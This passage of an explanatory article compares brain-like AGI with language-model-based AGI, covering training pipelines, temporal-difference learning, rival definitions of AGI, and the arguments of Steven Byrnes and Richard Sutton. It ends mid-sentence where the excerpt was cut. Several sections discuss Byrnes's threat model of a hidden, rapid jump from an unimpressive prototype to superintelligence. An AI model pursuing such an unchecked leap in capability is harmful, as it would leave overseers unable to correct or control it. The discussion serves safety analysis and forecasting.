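# Whether Brain-Like AGI Would Arrive Before Language-Model-Based AGI

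## Language models, brain algorithms and what it means to arrive first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including learning unfamiliar work, without people steering it. The leading AI companies are trying to reach it with large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Language-model-based AGI would get its abilities mainly from such a model, after further training and with access to tools. Some researchers instead expect brain-like AGI, built on a learning algorithm that works like the human brain's. Developers could copy that algorithm from neuroscience or reinvent it. Brain-like AGI would use the brain's methods of learning and deciding, but it need not simulate neurons.

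Hardly anyone in this dispute doubts that AGI is possible, since human brains already run some algorithm for general intelligence. People disagree about what a language model learns from its training. If predicting human writing, followed by practice on tasks that a computer can check, produces general reasoning, then companies can reach AGI mostly by doing more of what they already do. If it produces a huge stock of skills without the ability people used to acquire them, more of the same training may never be enough. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, takes the second view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of startups pursuing alternatives,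 reports that the doubters also disagree with each other, with some blaming the structure of the models and others the way developers train them.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Two people can forecast the same events and still disagree about which kind of AGI will come first, because they mean different things by "AGI" or "first".

### From web text to a working agent

Companies publish little about how they build their strongest models, so an open project gives the clearest view. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how six models were built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the team released the data, code and training logs. The largest model has about 375 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that store what it has learned.

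Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Some of this text was synthetic, as the team's pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens for the model family, including worked solutions and rewritten documents.

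The team then continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. This stage increased how much text the model can handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and added records of AI agents at work. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now generally have such a "midtraining" stage, because ordinary pretraining text contains almost no examples of agents using tools. In their test at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 60.7% to 64.5%, with identical fine-tuning afterwards.

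A model at this point is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably do what a user wants. Developers address this with human feedback. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards which actions lead to good results. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers in this way, and its later training aims to align the model with a written "constitution" of values.

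In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a proof or a piece of code, a program tests the result in place of a human judge, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its largest model in each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in a practice environment, such as a sandboxed computer or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the weights of the five copies, which took a few minutes, and finished with imitation learning, in which the model learns to produce what a demonstrator would. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the imitation learning took 8.6 days.

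Customers use this model together with a program around it, often called a harness or scaffold. The harness passes the model's commands to a browser or a terminal, feeds the results back as text, saves notes to files and can start more copies of the model. The combined system can do much more than chat. Anthropic's page on *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, describes it running engineering work for days and coordinating more than a thousand subagents.

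The weights normally stay fixed during all of that work. The developer documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, lists a knowledge date of April 30, 2026 and a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anything Astra learns on a job has to fit in that window or in files that the harness stores and feeds back later. Using information in the current input without changing the weights is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the context. New knowledge enters the weights only when OpenAI does more training.

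### What a brain-like algorithm would do

Nobody can write a comparable manual for the brain. The usual account starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Byrnes describes it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections and is repeated across some 100 million similar units of about six layers each. In this account, the cortex learns a world model, which predicts what the senses will deliver next and what would follow from different actions. Genes probably supply part of this model since, as Transformer notes, babies only minutes old already prefer blobs arranged like a face.

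Pretraining also relies on prediction, but the two approaches differ in what the system predicts. A language model mostly predicts the next piece of a record that somebody else made, while an animal predicts the results of its own actions and then observes what happens. In NVIDIA's recipe, for example, Singhal and colleagues train the model on records of agents at work, but they teach it to produce only the agent's commands and not the computer's responses, because including the responses made the final model worse.

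A language model may still form a world model as a by-product. Researchers trained a small one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board, even though the board was not in its training data. Other researchers trained models that gave nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but found that the models' internal map contained many impossible streets. Transformer reports both results and calls the evidence mixed.

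A world model does not make anything worth doing. For that the brain needs a reward signal, and here the theory is exact. Temporal-difference learning keeps, for each situation s, an estimate V(s) of the reward that will follow from there. After every step the learner compares its old estimate with a better-informed one, which combines the reward r it just received with its estimate for the new situation s′. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

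δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a rat is at a maze junction with V = 4, and γ = 0.9. The rat turns left, finds a crumb worth 1 and enters a corridor with V = 5, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The turn went better than expected, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the junction's value rises by 0.15 to 4.15. If the rat had found no crumb and reached a dead end with V = 0, δ would have been −4 and the value would have dropped to 3.6.

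Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out this mathematics in the 1980s, years before anyone linked it to dopamine. Many dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward is a surprise, stop reacting to the reward once a cue reliably predicts it, and fall below their normal rate when the predicted reward doesn't come. These responses match a positive, zero and negative δ, respectively. Transformer writes that the same algorithm powers the dopamine system. That is a bit too strong, because dopamine neurons also respond to movement and novelty, but dopamine seems to carry part of the signal.

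The rat described so far has to walk down a corridor to learn about it. With a world model, it could compare corridors before moving. Suppose its model predicts that left gives a crumb worth 1 and then a place with V = 5, while right gives a crumb worth 3 and then a place with V = 2. Left comes to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and right to 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, so left is better even though its first crumb is worth less. Learning a world model and planning with it is called model-based reinforcement learning, and longer plans chain many such predictions together. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat specialized software at several board games, planned by searching through possible moves, but its makers had built in the rules of each game. Nobody can give an agent the rules of a kitchen or a market, so an agent there has to learn them. So far, agents that plan with learned models manage fairly short,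 specific tasks.

The brain does all of this throughout life. Each step adjusts both the values and the model, and the weights are never frozen for release. This is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience throughout a system's working life.

Today's AI already has one part of the sketch, reward learning, which engineers have used in some form for decades. Byrnes thinks the missing part is in the cortex. He concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works, since there are dozens of conflicting theories of its layers and the simulations built on them are toy models. Others think the missing part is in the older structures beneath the cortex that handle reward and the choice of actions. On that view, AGI might turn out to be a language model with some extra parts attached, which would make it much harder to say which approach arrived first.

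### Four events that can each count as first

One kind of AGI could "arrive first" by being the first to have its key idea discovered, produce a working prototype, reach AGI-level performance, or come into wide use. These milestones may come in a different order for each kind. Language models were widely used long before anyone could argue that they were AGI. Byrnes expects the opposite order for brain-like AGI. He thinks that once a prototype does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence, and nobody will deploy it in between, even inside the company that built it. If he is right, brain-like AI will look irrelevant by every commercial measure until shortly before it overtakes everything else.

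An invented history shows how the verdicts can split.

| Event | Language-model-based AGI | Brain-like AGI | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key idea found | 2017 | 2028 | Language model |
| Working prototype | 2020 | 2033 | Language model |
| AGI-level performance | 2035 | 2034 | Brain-like |
| AGI in wide use | 2036 | 2038 | Language model |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, because a company with millions of customers can release a new model to them within weeks, while a small laboratory with an unfamiliar and possibly dangerous system might hold it back for years. Established companies also hold models back. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests, then gave it to a limited set of organizations before the public. Most of the dispute is about AGI-level performance, so from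 here on "first" means first to reach that level.

### What counts as AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because they could do an open-ended range of things without direct training for them. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds by contrast that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a language model and would learn much better. Musser (2026) describes both positions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Each comes close to deciding by definition which kind of AGI arrives first. Language models became AGI years ago if breadth is enough, but they can hardly qualify if the definition includes learning from little data, because they need trillions of tokens.

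OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as proof that the term is now marketing. A definition of AGI is more useful here if a system could fail to meet it.

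Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they turn this definition into a benchmark. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, adapt the tests psychologists use on people, and give each ability 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, and a model with a zero there cannot score above 90% overall, however good it is at mathematics. Those scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A grader would also have to decide whether notes in a harness's files count as memory. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools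 as workarounds that hide the weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on judging claims to have reached AGI, points out that the definition also leaves open whether performance under a person's prompting is enough or the system must work independently.

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this standard depends heavily on which work counts. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces how common definitions dropped physical tasks as robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, until AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The economic standard also doesn't specify how a system must learn. If a company retrains its model every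 few months and the model does most office jobs better than people, having frozen weights between retrainings doesn't disqualify it.

Byrnes sets a harder test, writing that an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. Almost no individual human could pass, but Byrnes is comparing designs, and people, alone or in groups, have built such companies with one basic brain design and no outside intelligence to keep the project on track. That comparison is reasonable up to a point, and the test covers something the others can miss, which is whether a system can keep learning and correcting itself for years unaided. But it is a poor way to date AGI, because companies take years to grow and a system that had the ability today would not show it until much later.

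A language-model agent in 2030 might outperform people at most jobs but retain nothing between retrainings and need a person to correct it every few weeks. A year later, a brain-like system might pass every test. The language model would be the first AGI by OpenAI's definition, if "highly autonomous" allows for occasional correction. But it would score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure and fail Byrnes's test, so the brain-like system would be first by both of those standards. The brain-like system would also be first if AGI means doing nearly all intellectual work, including unfamiliar work, without steering, a definition that, unlike Byrnes's test, doesn't require making a billion dollars.

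## The case that only a brain-like algorithm will reach AGI

Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come first, but he doesn't think anyone is close to building it. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and works at the Astera Institute, hopes that the people trying to reverse-engineer the cortex will keep failing until someone knows how to make the result safe. He argues that language models will never reach AGI, so something else will get there first, however late, and that the human brain is the only working example of an alternative. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that language models won't reach AGI, "not soon, not ever", even if they also learn from images and video, get more RLVR, or run inside better scaffolding.

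The argument depends mostly on the claim that language models can't reach AGI, which he presents in the essay as a belief he won't defend there. Even if that claim is true, AGI may not have to be brain-like. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply in the comments, wouldn't consider brain-like AGI more likely than not even if AGI required something very different from a language model.

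### What the human brain shows

Byrnes thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for this with enormous computation and laborious engineering. If a company wants AI to do industrial design, he thinks a copy of the AI will just work out how to do the job, as a new employee does, without anyone having to adapt it. A person at the controls of an unfamiliar robot likewise gets much better within a few hours, with no research project beforehand. Byrnes says economists instead expect human engineers to spend a long time adapting AI to the job, while people who expect AGI from language models think other AIs will do the adapting.

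One commenter didn't see why this matters, since people also go to school, and if an AI can arrange its own training quickly and cheaply, the outcome is the same. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. People who expect AGI from language models would have the AI learn this from the emails and files of many successful restaurateurs, or by practicing in a simulated restaurant. No human owner has ever learned either way, and for plenty of jobs the data would be expensive or don't exist. He conceded that if such training were always quick, cheap and possible, the distinction wouldn't matter much for how fast AI advances.

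His evidence for such a core comes from the brain. Human intelligence is good evidence that AGI is possible, but it isn't evidence that language models will fail to reach it. Similarly, birds proved that flight was possible, but they were no evidence that a fixed wing would fail.

If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm throughout, general intelligence doesn't need a separate mechanism for each ability. But the transformer, the network design behind most language models, also learns text, images, sound and code with much the same machinery, and both sides already believe that one algorithm can be enough.

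The genome limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. That is far too little to hold what an adult knows, so people must learn most of it, using an algorithm that genes can specify. But the limit is loose. Another commenter pointed out that the genome has room for 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. The brain's algorithm is also not unique in having a short description. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, which still took many years of research to develop.

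The strongest premise against language models is historical. Humans invented farming, science and computers with a brain design that has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. None of these inventions has any obvious connection to life on the savannah, so evolution can't have prepared people for them one by one. Language models, by contrast, start from the written record of what people worked out. Byrnes doubts that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new human data, would learn enough after training to build new fields of knowledge as people did.

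But human brains were slow too. Our species is around 300,000 years old and farming is around 12,000, so people with much the same brains went without farming for most of that time. Whatever changed, people by then were building on what earlier generations had handed down, and a language model gets that inheritance in pretraining. The comparison with chimpanzees can also support the case for language models, because the most obvious difference is that our brains are about three times as large, which resembles scaling.

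Someone could accept all these premises and still think language models are another route to the same abilities. To rule that out, Byrnes needs an argument about language models themselves.

### Why the useful part would come last

The argument he does give is that a language model gets nearly all its power from imitating human text. He thinks imitation produces impressive abilities early but has a natural ceiling at what people already know. He defended the first claim again in July 2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One reader took from it that imitation teaches a model something with every token, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new.

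In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes gave a rough estimate of how much RLVR adds compared with pretraining. He cited an experiment in which a model trained with RLVR got the right answer on its first try, but the same model without that training usually found it within a thousand tries. Picking the best of a thousand attempts takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and he thinks pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands of bits. He wasn't sure how far to trust experiments from outside the big companies, which may know better methods.

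The claim that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge looks weaker than it did when Byrnes wrote the essay. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and there was no proof in any human text for it to imitate. Byrnes had already taken a narrower position in the interview. He allowed that a language model might come up with a new mathematical concept when existing work had brought one within reach, but he doubts that it could then absorb the concept and keep building on it for months.

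A brain-like learner would have to work all of this out for itself. A person who hears something they don't understand says "huh?" instead of repeating it. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language around them, created a new sign language. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which started from random play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it superhuman after that took very little.

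He concludes that anything that could stop a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from looking relevant. To look relevant, it would have to use language and do intellectual work that language models can't, and until then it would attract little money or attention. He expects it to look like probabilistic programming does today, a small field that has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but that most people ignore. The right idea may already be ten years old.

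Byrnes puts numbers on this picture, and he offers them as guesses.

| What Byrnes is estimating | His guess in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Time until the new approach arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Hardware to train a human-level system from scratch | About one gaming graphics chip |
| Research between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that research | 0 to 2 years |
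| One training run, from random connections to adult level | Perhaps a couple of weeks |

The first row is based mostly on how fast AI has changed before. Language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. Byrnes doubts that anyone will reach brain-like AGI in under five years, given the current state of research, and he says it could take more than 25. In October 2025 he objected when another writer called it extremely unlikely that a new approach could go from conception to AGI within seven years. He took this to mean a chance below 0.1%, and wrote that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if the figure had been "below 20%". So he seems to think most of the probability lies in the 2030s and 2040s or later.

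The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the boldest of these guesses. Byrnes reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, as describing millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. He thinks the crossing would be slow only if an odd bottleneck let a system do impressive things but held it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He also expects neuroscience to help, because once people understand in outline how the brain figures things out, they can consult some 100,000 papers on the details whenever they get stuck.

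Greenblatt isn't persuaded, because he expects crude versions of any new method to come first and to need far more computing power than the finished one. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also disputes the lesson from board games, since chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero's method needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled to strongly superhuman. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would go from unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks. This estimate applies only to the fast end of Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years.

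The commenter who brought up the 20 innovations suggested that finding the rest of them is a bottleneck. They argued that evolution works by small steps, so each innovation in the brain must have been useful when it appeared, and a machine with half of them should already be worth something, even if it might only match an unskilled worker or be very expensive to run. Byrnes replied that a system counts as impressive only once it does things that existing AI can't, and that it will be nearly finished by then. Someone else supported Byrnes by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece.

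This reply makes the forecast easier to defend but also less informative. Byrnes starts counting when a brain-like system first outdoes language models at something important. As language models improve, that point comes later and leaves less work to do afterwards, even if brain-like research goes no faster. Under his forecast, we can also learn almost nothing from a lack of visible progress, since he expects none until the last couple of years.

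### The objections to a missing algorithm

One objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak parallels, because nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for a better suitcase. His example of causal inference is closer, since researchers were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

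He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, then still open despite a $1 million prize, and said that a proof might be short and elegant and still take people a very long time to find. The hypothesis has since been proved, but his general point still holds, because the proof had been there to find since the problem was posed in 1859. AI helped find the proof, which is a little awkward for Byrnes because he expects human researchers to discover the next kind of AI, with language models as useful tools.

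A more direct objection is that machine learning may already have the supposedly missing algorithm. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Brains can't run backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, in the form engineers use. But if the cortex does something equivalent by other means, neuroscientists could be observing a familiar algorithm without recognizing it. The same commenter noted that several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well but not much better, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader concluded from the same fact that the bottleneck could be the whole approach these designs share.

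Byrnes's essay contains a partial answer to Millidge. If any theory of the cortex were correct and complete, someone could use it to write a program that does what the cortex does, but today's simulations are toys. This argument counts against most published theories of the cortex. It is weaker against Millidge's view, which treats language models as the working programs, because language models are not toys. Byrnes would say that they still can't do everything a person can. The disagreement is then about the limits of language models again, which studying the cortex can't settle.

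Another commenter, who has built models of the basal ganglia, agreed that something is missing but thought it lay in the structures beneath the cortex. The commenter said the cortex seems to do roughly what a transformer does, building a big predictive model of the world, so AGI will probably be a language model with "some extra stuff stapled" on. When a different reader suggested adding models of brain parts to language models, Byrnes answered that the cortex is the "secret sauce". He wrote that the other parts are either irrelevant to language models or use methods their builders already know, such as temporal-difference learning and negative feedback. In the interview, he said he expects ordinary reinforcement learning on top of a better learning algorithm and world model.

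But people can know about a part without having made it work inside a language model that acts for months at a time, and Byrnes's reply doesn't rule out that getting it to work is most of what's left to do. If the commenter is right, the companies that already have the language models are best placed to do that work.

### From a plateau to a chess engine

Byrnes has changed how he states his view of language models more than the view itself. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (April 2023), he called himself a "plateau-ist", someone who thinks language models will stop improving before they can transform the world. A footnote allowed for a weaker version, in which they only slow down enough for something else to overtake them. Neither has happened so far.

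In June 2026 he added a note saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", which he blamed on sloppy thinking. He now compares language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023), but none of them is going to take over the world. On an exam that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, every version would be stuck at 50%. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things but always be bad at others, which might be essential.

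The new version fits the record better, since language models haven't stopped improving, but it is harder to test. A rising benchmark score now counts against Byrnes only if the benchmark measures something he thinks language models will always be bad at, so he needs to say what those things are. In the interview he gave two examples that a laboratory could test. He guessed that a coding agent would be worse than he would at using a complicated programming language that he had invented over a year and kept off the internet. He also expected a language model without reinforcement learning to be pretty bad at controlling an oddly shaped robot body with a joystick, even after a month of practice.

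The interviewer asked Byrnes whether he was surprised that language models could already complete tasks that take several hours. Byrnes said he had never had a strong opinion on how far they would go, but that they can do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess. He hadn't yet installed a coding agent himself. He would still bet, without great confidence, against AI taking over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years.

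None of this has changed his main conclusion. On December 4, Byrnes (2026) wrote in *My AGI safety research* that he is working on the same danger he has had in mind since 2019. He still thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He copied the passage from the previous year's review with minor updates.

### The reasons he doesn't publish

Byrnes has only partly explained why he thinks language models can't reach AGI. In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote that he has "various idiosyncratic grand ideas" about what powerful AI needs and what language models lack. He reasoned that publishing these ideas could help someone build dangerous AI sooner if they are right, and that it is just as well not to spread them if they are wrong. In June 2026 he said that he had never published a full case against language models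 becoming superintelligent, even with much more and better RLVR, and had no plans to. Parts of the case appear in his posts, and the most developed part is about learning after training.

This policy is sensible given his beliefs, but it weakens his argument because readers can't fully check the claim that everything else depends on. They can't rely on his track record in AI forecasting either, since he has described it as basically nonexistent.

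Private reasons are also not very rare in this field, and they conflict. A commenter on the 2023 post agreed that language models will never reach AGI and, like Byrnes, preferred not to say much about why. But the commenter hinted that what's needed isn't too different from what companies already deploy, while Byrnes thinks it is very different. At least one of them is wrong, and nobody else can tell which from what they have published.

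Readers therefore have to estimate the most important number themselves, the chance that language models never reach AGI. If someone puts it at 30%, the chance that language models fail and brain-like AGI comes first is somewhat lower, because a third approach might win. The 70% chance that language models do reach AGI adds little to the chance that brain-like AGI comes first if they are only a few years away from it, since Byrnes himself doubts that brain-like AGI will arrive before 2030.

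## The case that learning from experience will replace learning from text

Richard Sutton also expects something other than a language model to reach AGI, and unlike Byrnes, he has explained his reasons publicly. He helped invent temporal-difference learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. He bases his argument on the history of AI and on what any agent needs to learn, and says little about the brain.

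The short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from history that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Chess researchers tried to build in an understanding of chess, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In Sutton's account, researchers each time build in what they know, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and an approach based on search and learning overtakes theirs.

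Many people read Sutton's essay as an argument for language models, because they turn huge amounts of computation into ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this reading to Sutton in the September 2025 episode *Richard Sutton*. Sutton answered that language models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He said they scaled enormously by taking in the internet, but that the internet is finite and will eventually hold them back.

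The essay supports this prediction less well than it seems to. In its four cases, the losing methods were mostly hand-designed rules and features, and a language model contains very few of those. In speech and vision, the winning methods learned from human data, such as recordings that people had transcribed. The 1997 chess program did little learning of any kind. Go is the only case in which a program that learned from its own experience beat one that learned from human examples, and much of the argument therefore depends on Go.

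### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by expert human players and then played against itself for several months, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). In March 2016 it became the first program to beat a human world champion. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules and started with random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. It then beat the older program by 100 games to none, according to Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input*.

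DeepMind next extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the resulting program, AlphaZero, learns. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program uses the network to guide 800 simulated continuations, favoring moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. When the game ends, training shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves the search favored, and its estimate toward the actual result, so the network guides later searches better.

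| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied heavily on human expertise. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

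So human examples can become unnecessary, but it is less clear whether they were a handicap, because DeepMind also redesigned the program between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. The dates matter more than the scores for predicting which kind of AGI comes first. The program that started from human games beat the world champion 19 months before DeepMind published one that didn't need them. Patel similarly wrote in an essay after the interview that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started with human data. Someone could accept Sutton's lesson completely and still expect language models to reach AGI first and a system that learns only from experience to surpass them later.

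Board games also make it unusually easy to learn from experience. AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead. Games are fairly short, and the result is never in dispute. Because the opponent is an equally weak copy, even a player that moves at random wins sometimes and has something to learn from. AlphaZero also played very quickly, getting through 44 million chess games in training at more than 1,300 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. Someone learning to run a restaurant can't practice by opening that many restaurants.

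DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, but "general" here means that the same training method worked for three games. Patel raised a similar worry from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wondered whether reinforcement learning provides so little information that an agent can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton replied that DeepMind hadn't been trying to make one agent for all the games. He added that no current method, including those behind language models, reliably makes what a system learns in one situation carry over well to others.

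### What text leaves out

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and was once Sutton's student, agrees that games were not enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that game-playing agents never moved from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended reality, and that human data offered a way around this. They think agents can now make that move, and will have to, because the human data that can still improve a strong system are running out. An agent that generates its own data avoids this problem because the data improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

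Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from what happens in the world, and they call such rewards grounded. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, a system can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted. They suggest many other grounded rewards, including exam results, heart rate and profit. A system that learns ways of thinking from people can also inherit their errors. One that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it.

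In the interview, Sutton went further and said that language models have no goal and no ground truth. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so an agent can check and correct its beliefs while it works. He said that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that the model does predict what comes next, namely the next token, and that training corrects the prediction when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

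That understates what a model can learn from text. A lab notebook records the results of experiments, and a chess record includes the opponent's replies, so a model that predicts them well has to learn something about the consequences of actions. But other people chose those actions. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. In the hospital's records, people who took the drug die more often, even if it helps. A model that only reads the records could easily conclude that the drug is harmful, while giving it to some patients at random would show whether it helps. Sutton's argument is most convincing in cases like this, where a learner has to act to find out what its actions cause.

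Companies also generate synthetic data, which could get around the shortage of human text. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the startup Oak Lab with him, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting such simulators, and that an agent should instead learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

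### An agent that sets its own subtasks

Sutton's design for such an agent is called OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge". It builds on an agent with four parts: a value function (the V of temporal-difference learning), a world model, a policy that chooses actions, and a perception component that works out what situation the agent is in. The world model learns from everything the agent senses, which is Sutton's answer to the worry that rewards carry too little information.

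The hard part is planning far ahead. Nobody plans a flight to another city one muscle movement at a time, so the agent needs larger units, and OaK has to invent them. Its unit is an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, gives five steps, which the agent would repeat throughout its life:

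1. Construct a feature, meaning some property of situations that might be worth noticing.
2. Set a subtask of reaching a situation that has this feature.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask.
4. Learn a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. Plan with these models, so that one step of planning can cover a whole option.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the last four steps in a tiny world of two rooms with a hallway between them. Reaching a goal in the second room pays 1, and each step through part of the first room costs 1. The subtask is to reach the hallway. Earlier methods often ignored the main reward during a subtask, so the agent would take the shortest path, straight through the penalties. Sutton and colleagues keep the main reward and add a bonus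 for stopping in the right place. Stopping in situation s is worth

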